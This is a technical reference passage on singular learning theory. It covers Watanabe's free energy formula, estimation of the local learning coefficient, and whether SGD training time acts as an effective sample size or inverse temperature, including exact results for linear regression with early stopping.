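# Training time as a substitute for sample size in singular learning theory

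## The hypothesis and the theory behind it

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian inference behaves in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it with students and collaborators for more than two decades. One of its results is that as a Bayesian learner sees more data, most of the probability shifts, often abruptly, from simple solutions that fit poorly to complicated solutions that fit well.

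Engineers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than Bayesian inference. SGD starts with a single parameter setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce a measure of error. Networks trained this way also often learn in stages, with the error levelling off, dropping, and levelling off again. In 2023, researchers conjectured that these stages mirror the Bayesian sequence, with training time in place of the amount of data. If that were right, theorems about the amount of data would yield predictions about training runs. But training steps differ from data points, and the theorems apply only to data points.

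### Two learning processes

Write w for the full list of a network's parameters. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) that records how plausible each w is before any data arrive. It then receives n independent data points. The loss L_n(w) is the average, over those points, of minus the log-probability that the network with parameters w gives them. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

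p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w))

A parameter that predicts badly has a high loss, and its share of the posterior shrinks exponentially as n grows. "Learning", for a Bayesian statistician, is this movement of probability across the parameter space as the sample size n increases. There is no clock in it. The posterior for a given thousand data points is the same whether a computer finds it in a second or in a year, and the order of the points makes no difference. (Statisticians sometimes raise the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature, which puts nβ where n stands above and gives a tempered posterior. Ordinary Bayesian inference is the case β = 1.)

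SGD holds a single w, usually random at the start, rather than a distribution. At each step it computes the direction in which the loss on a batch of B examples rises fastest, then moves w a small distance in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets that distance, and training time t is the number of steps so far. With very small steps and no batch noise, the path becomes a smooth curve called the gradient flow, and t is the elapsed time along it. Practitioners use this kind of search because exact Bayesian inference is computationally infeasible, as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out. But of the learning methods for singular models, statisticians understand Bayesian learning best, according to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024).

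How t relates to n depends on whether examples recur. In single-pass (online) training, every batch is new, so t steps with batch size B use tB samples, and tB is the obvious candidate for n. In multi-pass (offline) training, the algorithm goes through a fixed dataset repeatedly, and each pass is called an epoch. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) trained a small autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) on 1,000 samples, in batches of 20, for 4,500 epochs. The network took 225,000 steps and was shown 4.5 million examples, counting repeats, but the dataset never grew, so the Bayesian posterior stayed the same throughout. If a network trained this way still passes through stages, a growing sample size cannot be the reason, and something about the steps themselves must play that role.

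### Why the Gaussian picture fails for neural networks

Classical statistics has a simple account of how the posterior develops in regular models. A model is regular if different parameters give different probability distributions and any infinitesimal change in the parameters changes the distribution (technically, the Fisher information matrix is invertible). Near the best parameter, the loss is shaped like a bowl, a sum of squares with one square for every parameter, and the posterior settles into a Gaussian bump at the bottom. As the sample size n grows, the bump narrows in proportion to 1/√n, without any sudden jumps.

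A model that breaks either condition is singular. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), networks of virtually any architecture are singular. For example, a network may have a hidden unit with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling every weight and bias that feeds this unit and halving every weight that leads out of it doesn't change the function the network computes. If the weights leading out are zero, the weights leading in can take any value without changing the function.

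The doubling symmetry is not very interesting because it holds everywhere in the parameter space, so one could factor it out and carry on as before. The freedom in the second example exists only in some places. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, emphasized this difference in a podcast interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He said that different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy, and that the theory is about how these trade off against one another.

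A model with two parameters illustrates the problem. Suppose it predicts y = abx when the true value of y is always 0. The loss is then proportional to a²b², which is zero along both axes of the (a, b) plane. From the origin, changing either parameter alone keeps the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The set of perfect solutions is therefore a cross, and no Gaussian has that shape, however narrow it is.

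The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures the degeneracy around a solution. The set of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε has a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. A low λ means that this volume shrinks slowly and that many nearby parameters do almost as well. Such a solution is simpler in the sense that it takes less precision to specify. Where the loss is locally a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. In Murfet's ten-parameter example, λ is 5 if the loss near a solution uses all ten parameters, and 4 if it uses eight and leaves two directions free. For the cross, λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for a regular model with two parameters. Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999) states that, for the coefficient of a whole model, 2λ equals the number of parameters in regular models and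 is smaller in non-regular ones such as neural networks.

### The free energy formula and the critical sample size

Divide the parameter space into regions, each around one kind of solution, and call each region a phase. The posterior mass of phase A is proportional to the integral of φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) over A. Minus the logarithm of that integral is the free energy of the phase, F_n(A), so the phase with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior mass. Watanabe's central theorem gives its behaviour for large n. In the local form that Chen and colleagues use, where w_A is the parameter with the lowest loss in A, it reads

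F_n(A) = n L_n(w_A) + λ_A log n − (m_A − 1) log log n + bounded terms

The first term measures fit. Every data point adds the average loss once more, so this term grows in proportion to n.

The second term penalizes complexity, and its form follows from the volume rule for λ. At sample size n, the factor exp(−n L_n(w)) gives nearly equal weight to parameters whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The integral therefore measures, in effect, the volume of parameters within 1/n of the best loss in the phase. That volume is roughly n to the power −λ, so its negative logarithm is roughly λ log n. The penalty is larger for solutions surrounded by a smaller volume of parameters with similar loss.

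The multiplicity m_A in the third term is a whole number, equal to 1 in regular models and to 2 at the centre of the cross above. It matters little in practice, since log log n is still below 3 when n is a hundred million. The remaining terms, which contain the prior density of the phase and the random fluctuations of the sample, stay bounded as n grows. Chen and colleagues combine the last two groups into a single constant c_A for each phase.

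Now compare a simple, inaccurate phase A with a complex, accurate phase B. Write ΔL for the loss of B minus the loss of A, which is negative, and Δλ and Δc for the corresponding differences in λ and c. The two phases hold equal posterior mass when their free energies agree:

n ΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

If the constants are equal, this becomes n / log n = −Δλ / ΔL. The left side increases with n once n exceeds 3, so in that range there is at most one solution, the critical sample size. As n increases past it, the phase with more posterior mass changes from A to B, which is called a Bayesian phase transition. The more accurate phase eventually holds more mass because the benefit of accuracy grows like n, while the penalty for complexity grows only like log n.

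In an invented example, phase B has a loss 0.01 lower than phase A's and an LLC 2 higher. Phase B overtakes phase A in posterior mass when n / log n equals 200, between n = 1,456 and n = 1,457. (The equation has a second root just above n = 1, where the large-n formula does not apply.) At n = 1,000, phase A has about 45 times the posterior mass of phase B. At n = 2,000, phase B has about 120 times the mass of phase A. The posterior "jumps" in the sense that nearly all the probability moves to a different part of the parameter space over one doubling of the data, without having to pass through anything in between. Halving the loss gap to 0.005 delays the crossover to about n = 3,230. With the original gap, raising the constant of phase B by 1 delays it only from 1,457 to about 1,570, though the change would matter more at smaller sample sizes.

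The theory has two testable consequences. First, a Bayesian transition from A to B that lowers the loss should, as a rule, raise the LLC, because if B had a lower loss, λ and constant than A, A would never dominate the posterior and there would be no transition. Second, Chen and colleagues show that if the transition from A to B has a smaller critical sample size than the one from B to C, and the constants have no effect, the second transition must add more complexity per unit of loss removed. On a plot of loss against λ, the path through the phases therefore gets flatter.

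Murfet conceded to Filan that the formula is a theorem about n tending to infinity, while a critical sample size is a particular finite number. Nobody has good general control of the lower-order terms, and in a given system they could cancel the effect. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a predicted transition happens in the posterior, even before considering SGD.

### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

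Exact values of λ require hard algebraic geometry and are known for few models, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from the trained parameter w and run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with Gaussian noise added at every step and, here, a restoring pull that keeps the parameter near w. The sampler targets a tempered posterior over this neighbourhood, usually with β = 1/log n. When the loss is a sum of k squares, the average excess loss is k/2 divided by nβ, and λ is exactly k/2. The estimate is therefore nβ times the gap between the average loss of the sampled parameters and the loss at w. If the loss is flat in many directions around w, this gap is small and the estimate is low. Murfet reported accurate values for deep linear networks (products of matrices, with no nonlinearity between them) of up to a hundred million parameters, where the true λ is available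 for comparison. Language models allow no such check, and he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute level. In the autoencoder of Chen and colleagues, some highly degenerate points even gave negative estimates at the standard settings, although the true λ cannot be negative. The theory applies when w is a local minimum of the loss, and partway through training it may not be. The estimate also doesn't reveal a sample size, because it describes the loss landscape around the current parameters and the experimenter supplies n.

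### From sample size to training steps

Watanabe's 1999 paper already contained the expansion of the free energy for a whole model. Chen and colleagues trace the local version, in which the posterior moves from phase to phase as n grows, to section 7.6 of his book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), where they also find the first hint of the LLC. Watanabe sometimes writes about the two kinds of learning as if they were the same. His web page *Phase Transition in Machine Learning* explains how the posterior moves from one singularity to another as the sample size increases, then describes the "deep learning process" as multiple jumps of this sort, although the page's whole argument is about sample size.

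Meanwhile, research on training dynamics had reached a similar picture without singular learning theory. In deep linear networks, gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find a rough low-rank approximation first, then raise the rank step by step. A 2018 attempt to explain SGD's behaviour as a competition between energy and entropy came even closer to the free energy formula. Chen and colleagues say it misapplies the Laplace approximation, which assumes a Gaussian peak that singular models lack.

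The explicit conjecture came in July 2023 with developmental interpretability, a research programme that tries to understand a network by following how its internal structure forms during training. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* that most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions over training time are phase transitions in the sense of singular learning theory. They acknowledged that the two kinds of transition are "a priori different", and that a single training run resembles a single particle, for which a phase transition has no meaning in physics. They expected a connection because the geometry of the loss landscape both shapes the path of SGD and determines the phases of the posterior.

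A common cause is a reason to look for a resemblance, but it doesn't establish how close the resemblance will be. In a review of the programme, Vanessa Kosoy named the relation between ideal Bayesian inference and SGD as one of two missing pieces in the theory. She suggested that an extension might replace Bayesian inference with a tractable algorithm whose running time depends on some geometric quantity, just as the amount of data needed depends on λ.

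Murfet, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, has acknowledged the same gap. In a written exchange with a critic, he applied Watanabe's formula for generalisation error, in which the excess error falls as 1/n, to networks trained for a fixed number of steps. He wrote that this required "some hand-waving in the connection between training steps and number of samples". He told Filan that no rigorous theory currently justifies extending results about more samples to longer training. One assumes that the two processes are alike, makes a prediction on that basis, and then checks it.

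The idea's status has not changed much since. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the link between Bayesian transitions and stagewise learning under SGD as conjectural. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) calls the relation between Bayesian sampling and SGD a long-standing open question, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) treats it as open whether the theory predicts what gradient descent selects.

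### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The claim that "SGD learns in the same stages as a Bayesian" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. This reference therefore separates a weak, a middle and a strong version, a grading that the literature does not use.

In the weak version, the same critical points of the loss (points where its gradient vanishes) organise both processes. A phase of the posterior centres on such a point, and a plateau in training occurs near one. Chen and colleagues note that there are independent reasons to expect each half of this. Singular learning theory ties phases to singularities of the loss, and in nonlinear dynamics the critical points of a potential generally govern where trajectories go. The match is imperfect, because the free energy formula requires w_A to have the lowest loss in its region, whereas a run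 that leaves a plateau by moving downhill was near a saddle, where the loss decreases in at least one direction. The weak version also doesn't specify order, so the two processes could visit the same critical points in opposite orders.

The middle version, which Chen and colleagues named the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, adds a claim about order for one pair of phases at a time. It says that when a training run passes from the neighbourhood of one critical point to that of another (a dynamical transition), there is also a critical sample size at which the posterior's preference switches from the first phase to the second. A training transition that lowered both the loss and the LLC would contradict the hypothesis, unless the constants produced a matching Bayesian transition. The hypothesis does not claim that every Bayesian transition has a matching dynamical one. Chen and colleagues deny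 any *necessary* relation between the two kinds of transition, because the posterior can shift its mass between regions that are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier, whereas SGD has to travel between them.

In the strong version, training time substitutes for sample size through an increasing function n(t), the effective sample size. The network's solution at step t is the one the posterior would favour given n(t) data points. This implies the middle version, since a run that moves from A to B must have crossed a sample size at which B overtook A. The middle version does not imply the strong one, because every transition in a run could have a Bayesian antecedent while the critical sample sizes came in the wrong order, and then no increasing function would fit.

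The strong version is also too easy to satisfy with a single training run. If the run's transitions occur in the right order, one can always draw an increasing curve through the pairs of step and critical sample size, but that curve will predict nothing. The strong version makes a testable claim only if n(t) carries over from one run or task to another, or follows from quantities fixed beforehand, such as the batch size and the learning rate. This function must depend on the learning rate because, for small steps, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps to any given point on the path but leaves the critical sample sizes unchanged. Two runs from different initial parameters can also be in different phases at the same step, and a single n(t) cannot describe both because the posterior at a given n generally has one dominant phase.

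## What is exact: exchanging sample size for inverse temperature

For training time to replace sample size, something must change during a run on a fixed dataset that affects the posterior as new data would. The inverse temperature β is an obvious candidate. In the formula for the tempered posterior, β and the sample size n both multiply the loss, so raising β sharpens the posterior even when n stays the same. This exchange is an identity, but its scope is narrower than it seems.

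### Two phases swap at a critical value of nβ

For a given average loss L_n, the tempered weight φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)) depends on n and β only through their product. Ten thousand samples at β = 0.1 and one thousand at β = 1 would produce the same posterior if L_n were the same function in both cases.

The same product appears in the free energy. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, shows that the integral of exp(−nβ × excess loss) around the best parameters scales as (nβ)^−λ, apart from powers of log(nβ). The leading terms for a phase A are therefore

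F_{n,β}(A) ≈ nβ L_n(w_A) + λ_A log(nβ)

and two phases hold equal posterior mass when

nβ ΔL + Δλ log(nβ) + Δc = 0

This is the earlier equation for the critical sample size with nβ in place of n. In the invented example, where phase B's loss is 0.01 lower than phase A's and its LLC is 2 higher, the phases swap when nβ is about 1,457. With 1,000 samples, the ordinary posterior concentrates on A, but raising β above about 1.46 moves it to B without more data. With 10,000 samples, the ordinary posterior concentrates on B, and lowering β below about 0.146 moves it back to A.

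The second case comes up in practice because samplers that estimate the LLC usually set β = 1/log n. At n = 10,000, nβ is then about 1,086, and phase A would hold about 23 times the mass of phase B. At β = 1, phase B holds roughly 10^35 times the mass of phase A. With β = 1/log n, the sampler stays near a trained network in phase B only because a restoring term pulls it towards the trained parameters.

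*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to policies and their regret. In that extension, β may shrink to zero as n grows, provided that nβ still goes to infinity.

Watanabe proves, without a large-n approximation, that the posterior average of the training loss decreases as β rises, unless the loss is constant. The average of nL_n decreases at a rate equal to the variance of nL_n under the posterior. This variance is large near a crossover, because the posterior is split between two phases with different losses. If β rose slowly on a fixed dataset, the average training loss would therefore fall steeply at each crossover and more gently in between, which resembles the loss curve of a network that learns in stages.

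### Sampling noise and the factor √β

The loss L_n changes with the sample size, because it is an average over n particular examples and its random errors shrink as n grows. Raising β multiplies the whole loss, including those errors.

A model with one parameter makes the difference easy to see. Suppose the data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner estimates the mean from a flat prior. The tempered posterior is a Gaussian centred on the sample average, and its standard deviation is 1/√(nβ). The sample average itself typically misses the true mean by about 1/√n. Here are three learners with nβ = 100:

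| Samples n | Inverse temperature β | Width of the posterior | Typical error of its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |

All three posteriors are equally wide, but the first is centred a tenth of a width from the truth and the third is centred ten widths away, so the third puts almost no probability near the truth. The typical error of the centre divided by the width is √β.

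The same factor appears in singular models. Watanabe uses a theorem from algebraic geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities, to choose coordinates u in which the excess population loss is a simple product of even powers, written u^{2k}. (The population loss is the average over all possible data, and "excess" means the amount above its minimum.) In these coordinates the excess loss on the sample is

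u^{2k} − u^k ξ_n(u) / √n

Here ξ_n is a random function with mean zero. It converges to a Gaussian process as n grows, so its typical size settles down instead of shrinking. Now multiply by −nβ and write s for nβu^{2k}. The exponent of the posterior becomes

−s + √β √s ξ_n(u)

if ξ_n absorbs the sign of u^k. The first term contains n and β only inside the product, but the second keeps a separate factor √β. A posterior with many samples at a high temperature is therefore less noisy than one with few samples at β = 1, even if the products are equal.

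This noise also affects when transitions happen. Suppose that in the invented example the difference in loss between the two phases has a standard deviation of 0.14 across data points. At β = 1, the log-odds between the phases then have a standard deviation of about 5.3 at the crossover, which moves the critical sample size by roughly 600 in either direction. With a hundred times as many samples and β = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.53, and the critical product of sample size and β moves by only about 60.

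If β goes to zero while n goes to infinity, with nβ fixed at N, the random term disappears, L_n approaches the population loss L, and the posterior becomes proportional to φ(w) exp(−N L(w)). Physicists who study learning call this the high-temperature limit. In this limit the posterior depends on n and β only through their product, so scaling n has the same effect as scaling β by the same factor.

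At the usual setting β = 1/log n, an LLC estimate approaches its limit slowly. Watanabe's theorem implies that its leading random error is U_n √(λ/(2 log n)), where U_n has mean zero and, if the model can represent the true distribution, a variance below 1. For λ = 10 and a million samples, the standard deviation could be as high as 0.6. With a trillion samples, it could still be as high as 0.43. In regular models U_n is zero, because a fluctuation that lowers the loss on one side of the best parameter raises it equally on the other side. Many singular models have the same symmetry, but Watanabe gives a three-parameter neural network, with λ = 3/4, for which this argument fails.

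The derivation also requires that, as parameters approach the best one, the variance across examples of the difference between their loss and the best parameter's loss shrinks at least in proportion to the excess loss. Watanabe notes that this condition holds if the model is regular or contains the true distribution, and that it can fail otherwise. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proves the condition for global minima under its assumptions, but it has to be checked at degenerate local minima that are not global. This matters for phase transitions because the simple, inaccurate phase at the start of a transition is usually such a minimum. If the population loss replaces the sample loss, as in the high-temperature limit, the free energy formula holds at every local minimum without the condition.

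### Equal products do not mean equal predictions

A learner with few samples and a high β can be in the same phase as one with many samples, and still predict much worse. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the expected generalisation error, which is the excess loss on new data when the learner averages its predictions over the posterior. For large n it is approximately

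((λ − ν)/β + ν) / n

The singular fluctuation ν measures how much the log-probabilities of the training examples vary across the posterior, and it can depend on β. In a regular model with d parameters that contains the true distribution, λ and ν both equal d/2. The temperature then cancels, leaving an error of d/(2n). With ten parameters, the error is 0.05 for 100 examples at β = 10 and 0.005 for 1,000 examples at β = 1, although nβ is 1,000 in both cases.

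In singular models the error does depend on β, but again not through nβ alone. If nβ is fixed at N, the formula becomes (λ + (β − 1)ν)/N, which is larger than λ/N whenever β is above 1. So raising β above 1 can move the posterior to the phase it would occupy with more data, but without reducing the error as much as more data would.

An older approach, in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017), leaves out β and treats the sample size itself as the inverse temperature. The loss corresponds to the energy, and the prior corresponds to the density of states (the number of physical states at each energy). Increasing the sample size is like cooling a physical system, which moves among many states when hot and stays near the lowest energy when cold.

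LaMont and Wiggins then define a "learning capacity" by analogy with heat capacity, which in physics is the rate at which energy rises with temperature. The learning capacity describes how fast predictions improve as the sample grows. For large samples it equals half the number of parameters in a regular model and λ in a singular one. They tested this on a model of a mixture of two species that decay at different rates. With 100 observations, the learning capacity was 1.5 when both species were equally common, as expected for three free parameters. When the second species was absent, its decay rate had no effect on the predictions, and the capacity fell to 0.61, close to the 0.5 expected for one parameter.

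LaMont and Wiggins also explored Watanabe's β and found that the two correspondences have many similar properties in large samples. They preferred the sample size because only β = 1 is ordinary Bayesian inference and because the derivative of the free energy with respect to β does not measure predictive performance.

The second reason shows where the exchange fails. Starting from β = 1, a learner can raise nβ by one either by adding an example or by raising β by 1/n. Adding an example adds the loss of the learner's prediction on an unseen example, while raising β adds the average loss on examples already in the dataset. By Watanabe's formulas, these amounts differ by ν/n on average. The difference is small for one step, but it has the same sign at every step because a learner fits its training examples better than new ones.

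*A Thermodynamic Structure of Asymptotic Inference* (2026) uses sample size and variance as its two state variables. It assumes that estimators become Gaussian in large samples, so its framework does not extend to singular models.

### Repeated data as a high inverse temperature

Values of β above 1 become relevant in multi-pass training. Suppose a Bayesian learner counts a dataset of n examples k times, as if every pass contained new observations. The probability of each example then enters the likelihood k times, so the posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−kn L_n(w)), which is exactly the tempered posterior with β = k.

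If SGD behaved like this learner, the autoencoder that Chen and colleagues trained for 4,500 epochs on 1,000 samples would finish at nβ = 4.5 million. But the factor √β would have grown to 67, so sampling noise from those 1,000 samples would matter far more than it would in an ordinary posterior with 4.5 million samples.

If ξ is positive and roughly constant nearby, the exponent −s + √β √s ξ has its maximum at s = βξ²/4. Since s = nβu^{2k}, the excess population loss at that point is ξ²/(4n), which does not depend on β. More repetition therefore concentrates the posterior around this point without moving it, and only a larger n brings the point closer to the truth. At β = ∞ the posterior is concentrated entirely on the parameters with the lowest training loss, which is maximum likelihood estimation. Watanabe notes that in singular models this method generalises worse than Bayesian averaging.

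The geometry around the training minimum can also differ from that of the population loss, which may have a singularity that the training loss lacks. Suppose a model predicts y = w²x when y is just noise with mean zero. The excess population loss is proportional to w⁴, so λ = 1/4. In a finite sample, however, the best-fitting slope is some small number c, positive or negative by chance, and the training loss varies as (w² − c)². If c is positive, the loss has two minima, at √c and −√c, and is quadratic near each, so λ = 1/2. If c is negative, the loss has one minimum, at zero, and rises like w² near it, so λ is again 1/2.

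This has little effect on an ordinary posterior, because c is only about 1/√n in size and changes nβL_n by an amount of order β. At β = 1 that change is too small to separate the two shapes clearly. After a hundred passes it is large enough, and the complexity penalty then grows as ½ log(nβ) instead of ¼ log(nβ). So the LLC that governs a posterior on endlessly repeated data is the one for the training loss, which need not equal the LLC in Watanabe's theorem for growing n.

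Repetition can cause transitions that fresh data would never cause. Suppose the invented example has a third phase, C, with the same population loss as B and an LLC that is 2 higher. Suppose also that C fits the noise in a particular dataset of 1,000 examples, so its training loss is 0.002 lower than B's. After one pass, C's total fit is better by 2, but its complexity penalty is higher by about 14, so B has more posterior mass. Each further pass adds 2 to C's advantage in fit, while the difference in complexity penalty grows only logarithmically, so C overtakes B on the tenth pass.

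With fresh data, C would not overtake B, because new examples contain new noise. The total advantage from fitting noise would stay around 2 while the penalty kept growing. If a network made this transition late in multi-pass training, the posterior would have no corresponding transition as n grows, even if the network sampled perfectly from the tempered posterior. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis would then be false for that transition.

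A learner can also give extra weight to a single example. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) assign example i its own exponent β_i. As β_i increases, the posterior average loss on another example j changes at a rate equal to minus the posterior covariance between the losses on i and j. When the posterior is split between two phases, this covariance gains a term equal to the product of the two phases' masses, times the difference between the phases in their loss on i, times the same difference for j. The term is largest in magnitude when the phases have equal mass. Lee and colleagues therefore predicted that the influence of one example on another could peak or change sign at a transition.

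Lee and colleagues tested this in a two-layer linear network trained on a small dataset of living things and their features. The network learned to separate animals from plants before it separated mammals from birds. The example "dog" first helped it learn "sparrow", since both are animals, and later made "sparrow" harder to learn. When they removed an example during only a short part of training, the loss changed most if they removed it when its estimated influence peaked.

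That last finding is about timing, which the weights β_i cannot represent because they only set how often each example counts. To follow changes during training, Lee and colleagues estimated a separate local posterior around the network at each checkpoint, so the information about time came from SGD.

### Do more epochs mean a lower temperature?

Critical periods show most clearly that timing matters. If an image classifier trains on blurred pictures for too many epochs before switching to sharp ones, its final accuracy on sharp pictures is lower, much as an untreated cataract in infancy can permanently weaken an eye.

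One proposed explanation of the critical period treats SGD as a sampler that explores the tempered posterior by small local moves, and assumes that β rises with every epoch. The posterior has one phase suited to blurred pictures and another suited to sharp ones. Early in training the temperature is high, and the sampler moves easily between the phases. As the temperature falls, moving between them becomes difficult, and the critical period ends at the epoch when a network in the blurred phase can no longer leave that phase. Smaller batches make the gradient noisier, which might raise the temperature, so under this explanation a smaller batch should prolong the critical period.

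One researcher has tested this informally on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. In the first experiment, the researcher varied the epoch at which training switched from blurred to sharp pictures and estimated the LLC of the resulting networks. The estimates only loosely indicated when the critical period ended.

The second experiment changed the batch size. With batches of 128, the curve of final accuracy against switching time had a kink between epochs 80 and 100. With batches of 64, the kink came between epochs 120 and 160, as the explanation predicts. With batches of 256, it was hard to tell whether the kink had moved earlier, though it had not moved later. Accuracy also declined smoothly as the switch came later, which a model with only two phases does not explain.

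Halving the batch size from 128 to 64 lengthened the critical period in both epochs and steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so halving the batch size doubles the number of steps per epoch. In steps, the kink moved from between about 31,000 and 39,000 to between about 94,000 and 125,000.

Still, the exact results about β support less of this explanation than its use of the posterior suggests. A learner for whom epochs really were inverse temperature would have, after j blurred epochs and k sharp ones, a posterior proportional to

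φ(w) exp(−n (j L_blur(w) + k L_sharp(w)))

If a learner depended only on the posterior, reversing the order in which it trained on blurred and sharp pictures would change nothing. It might well do worse on sharp pictures if it had seen many blurred ones, but no period of its training would be more critical than any other. A useful control would be to train one network on blurred pictures and then sharp ones, and another in the opposite order, with the same number of epochs on each kind. Any difference between them would have to come from something other than the posterior.

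The proposed explanation relies on the sampler getting stuck. But whether a sampler can leave a phase depends on the barrier between the phases, and the free energy formula has no term for that barrier. The value of nβ at which the sharp phase overtakes the blurred phase in posterior mass can be very different from the value at which the sampler stops crossing between them.

The explanation also combines two kinds of temperature. Counting the data k times gives β = k for any batch size. A temperature due to gradient noise would depend on the batch size and the learning rate, and the repetition argument does not imply that it falls from one epoch to the next when both are constant. The experiment varied the batch size, so its positive result is evidence about gradient noise. It did not test whether additional epochs lower the temperature.

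## Linear and Gaussian models, where time provably stands in for samples

The critical-period experiment did not settle whether longer training on a fixed dataset acts like a rising inverse temperature. Algebra can settle the question for linear regression, because the gradient path and the posterior both have exact formulas. In this setting, training time stands in for nβ to within a known factor. Steps and samples are related differently in online learning and with power-law data, and in one common case the effective sample size stops growing.

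### Early stopping as ridge regression

Suppose a linear model with weights w predicts y from a list of features, and the data are n examples whose noise has variance σ². A Bayesian learner gives each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ². Its posterior mean is the w that minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty ρ‖w‖², where

ρ = σ²/(nτ²)

Statisticians call this ridge regression. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and it weakens as n grows because the data count for more relative to the prior.

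Gradient flow has no penalty. It starts at w = 0 and heads for the weights that best fit the training data, so stopping it early also leaves the weights small. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compared the two methods. The squared error is shaped like a bowl, with some curvature c along each of the bowl's axes. Along that axis, gradient flow at time t has recovered a fraction 1 − e^{−ct} of the best-fitting value, while ridge recovers c/(c + ρ). If ρ = 1/t, the fraction for ridge becomes ct/(1 + ct):

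| ct | Gradient flow | Ridge with penalty 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.91 |

Gradient flow and the posterior mean both learn steep directions before shallow ones. For a direction to go from 10% to 90% recovered, t must grow by a factor of 22 under gradient flow, whereas n must grow by a factor of 81 for the posterior mean.

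Equating the penalties 1/t and σ²/(nτ²) gives t = nτ²/σ², so twice the training time corresponds to twice the data. On a fixed dataset n cannot change, but tempering can make up the difference. Raising the likelihood to the power β is the same as dividing the noise variance by β, which turns the match into

t = nβτ²/σ²

Gradient flow on a fixed dataset therefore approximately follows the means of tempered posteriors as the inverse temperature β increases. It comes close to the ordinary posterior mean (β = 1) at t = nτ²/σ², then continues towards the maximum likelihood fit (β = ∞).

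For k steps of gradient descent with a small learning rate ε, the elapsed time is kε, so nβ is about kεσ²/τ². The strong version of the hypothesis requires a function of this kind. If σ² is 1 and both τ² and ε are 0.01, each step adds one to nβ, so a run on 1,000 examples reaches β = 1 after 1,000 steps and β = 10 after 10,000.

Ali and colleagues compare gradient flow with ridge regression by their risk, the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights. They prove that the risk of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.6862 times the risk of ridge with penalty 1/t. The bound holds at every t, for any true weights and any features, as long as the noise has mean zero, constant variance and no correlation between examples. It also holds for prediction error at the training inputs. They prove it for prediction error at new inputs only on average over a prior on the true weights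 that treats all directions alike.

The proof compares the two columns of the table. Gradient flow always leaves less of the signal unlearned than ridge does, so its bias is smaller. It also passes on more of the noise, because it recovers a fraction up to about 1.30 times as large. This ratio peaks near ct = 1.8, and the square of its maximum is the constant in the bound.

A tighter bound holds when each method is tuned to its best setting. On average over the prior, the lowest risk along the gradient path is between 1 and 1.2147 times the lowest risk ridge can reach. Ali and colleagues could not find the best stopping time exactly, so they proved the upper limit at one particular time, t = nτ²/σ² in the notation used here. Stopping when β reaches 1 therefore gives a risk at most about 21% higher than that of the exact posterior mean.

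In simulations the gap was smaller. With 500 examples and 1,000 Gaussian features, the risk ratio never exceeded 1.2164 along the path, and the two methods' minimum risks differed by only 0.36%. Matching the methods by the length of their weight vectors, instead of by t = 1/ρ, reduced the largest ratio to 1.0050. Ali and colleagues had no theory for this closer match. A drawback of using this length to measure training time is that it can be found only by running the training.

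None of this makes the match exact. To recover the same fraction as gradient flow along an axis of curvature c, the posterior mean would need

nβ = (σ²/τ²)(e^{ct} − 1)/c

which depends on c. Suppose σ² = τ² and t = 10. The simple rule gives nβ = 10, but an axis with curvature 0.1 requires about 17 and an axis with curvature 1 requires about 22,000. No single effective sample size fits both axes. The risk bound survives because the enormous numbers arise only where both methods have already recovered most of the signal.

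Gradient flow has an exact Bayesian description in which the prior changes with training time while the sample size stays fixed. Ali and colleagues show that gradient flow at time t is the posterior mean for a Gaussian prior whose variance along each axis is (σ²/n)(e^{ct} − 1)/c. This prior widens as training continues, fastest along the steep axes, and it depends on the features in the dataset.

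### Natural gradient as a Kalman filter

Early stopping concerns training that reuses the same data. When each step uses a new example instead, the number of steps can stand in exactly for the sample size, provided the steps have the right size and shape.

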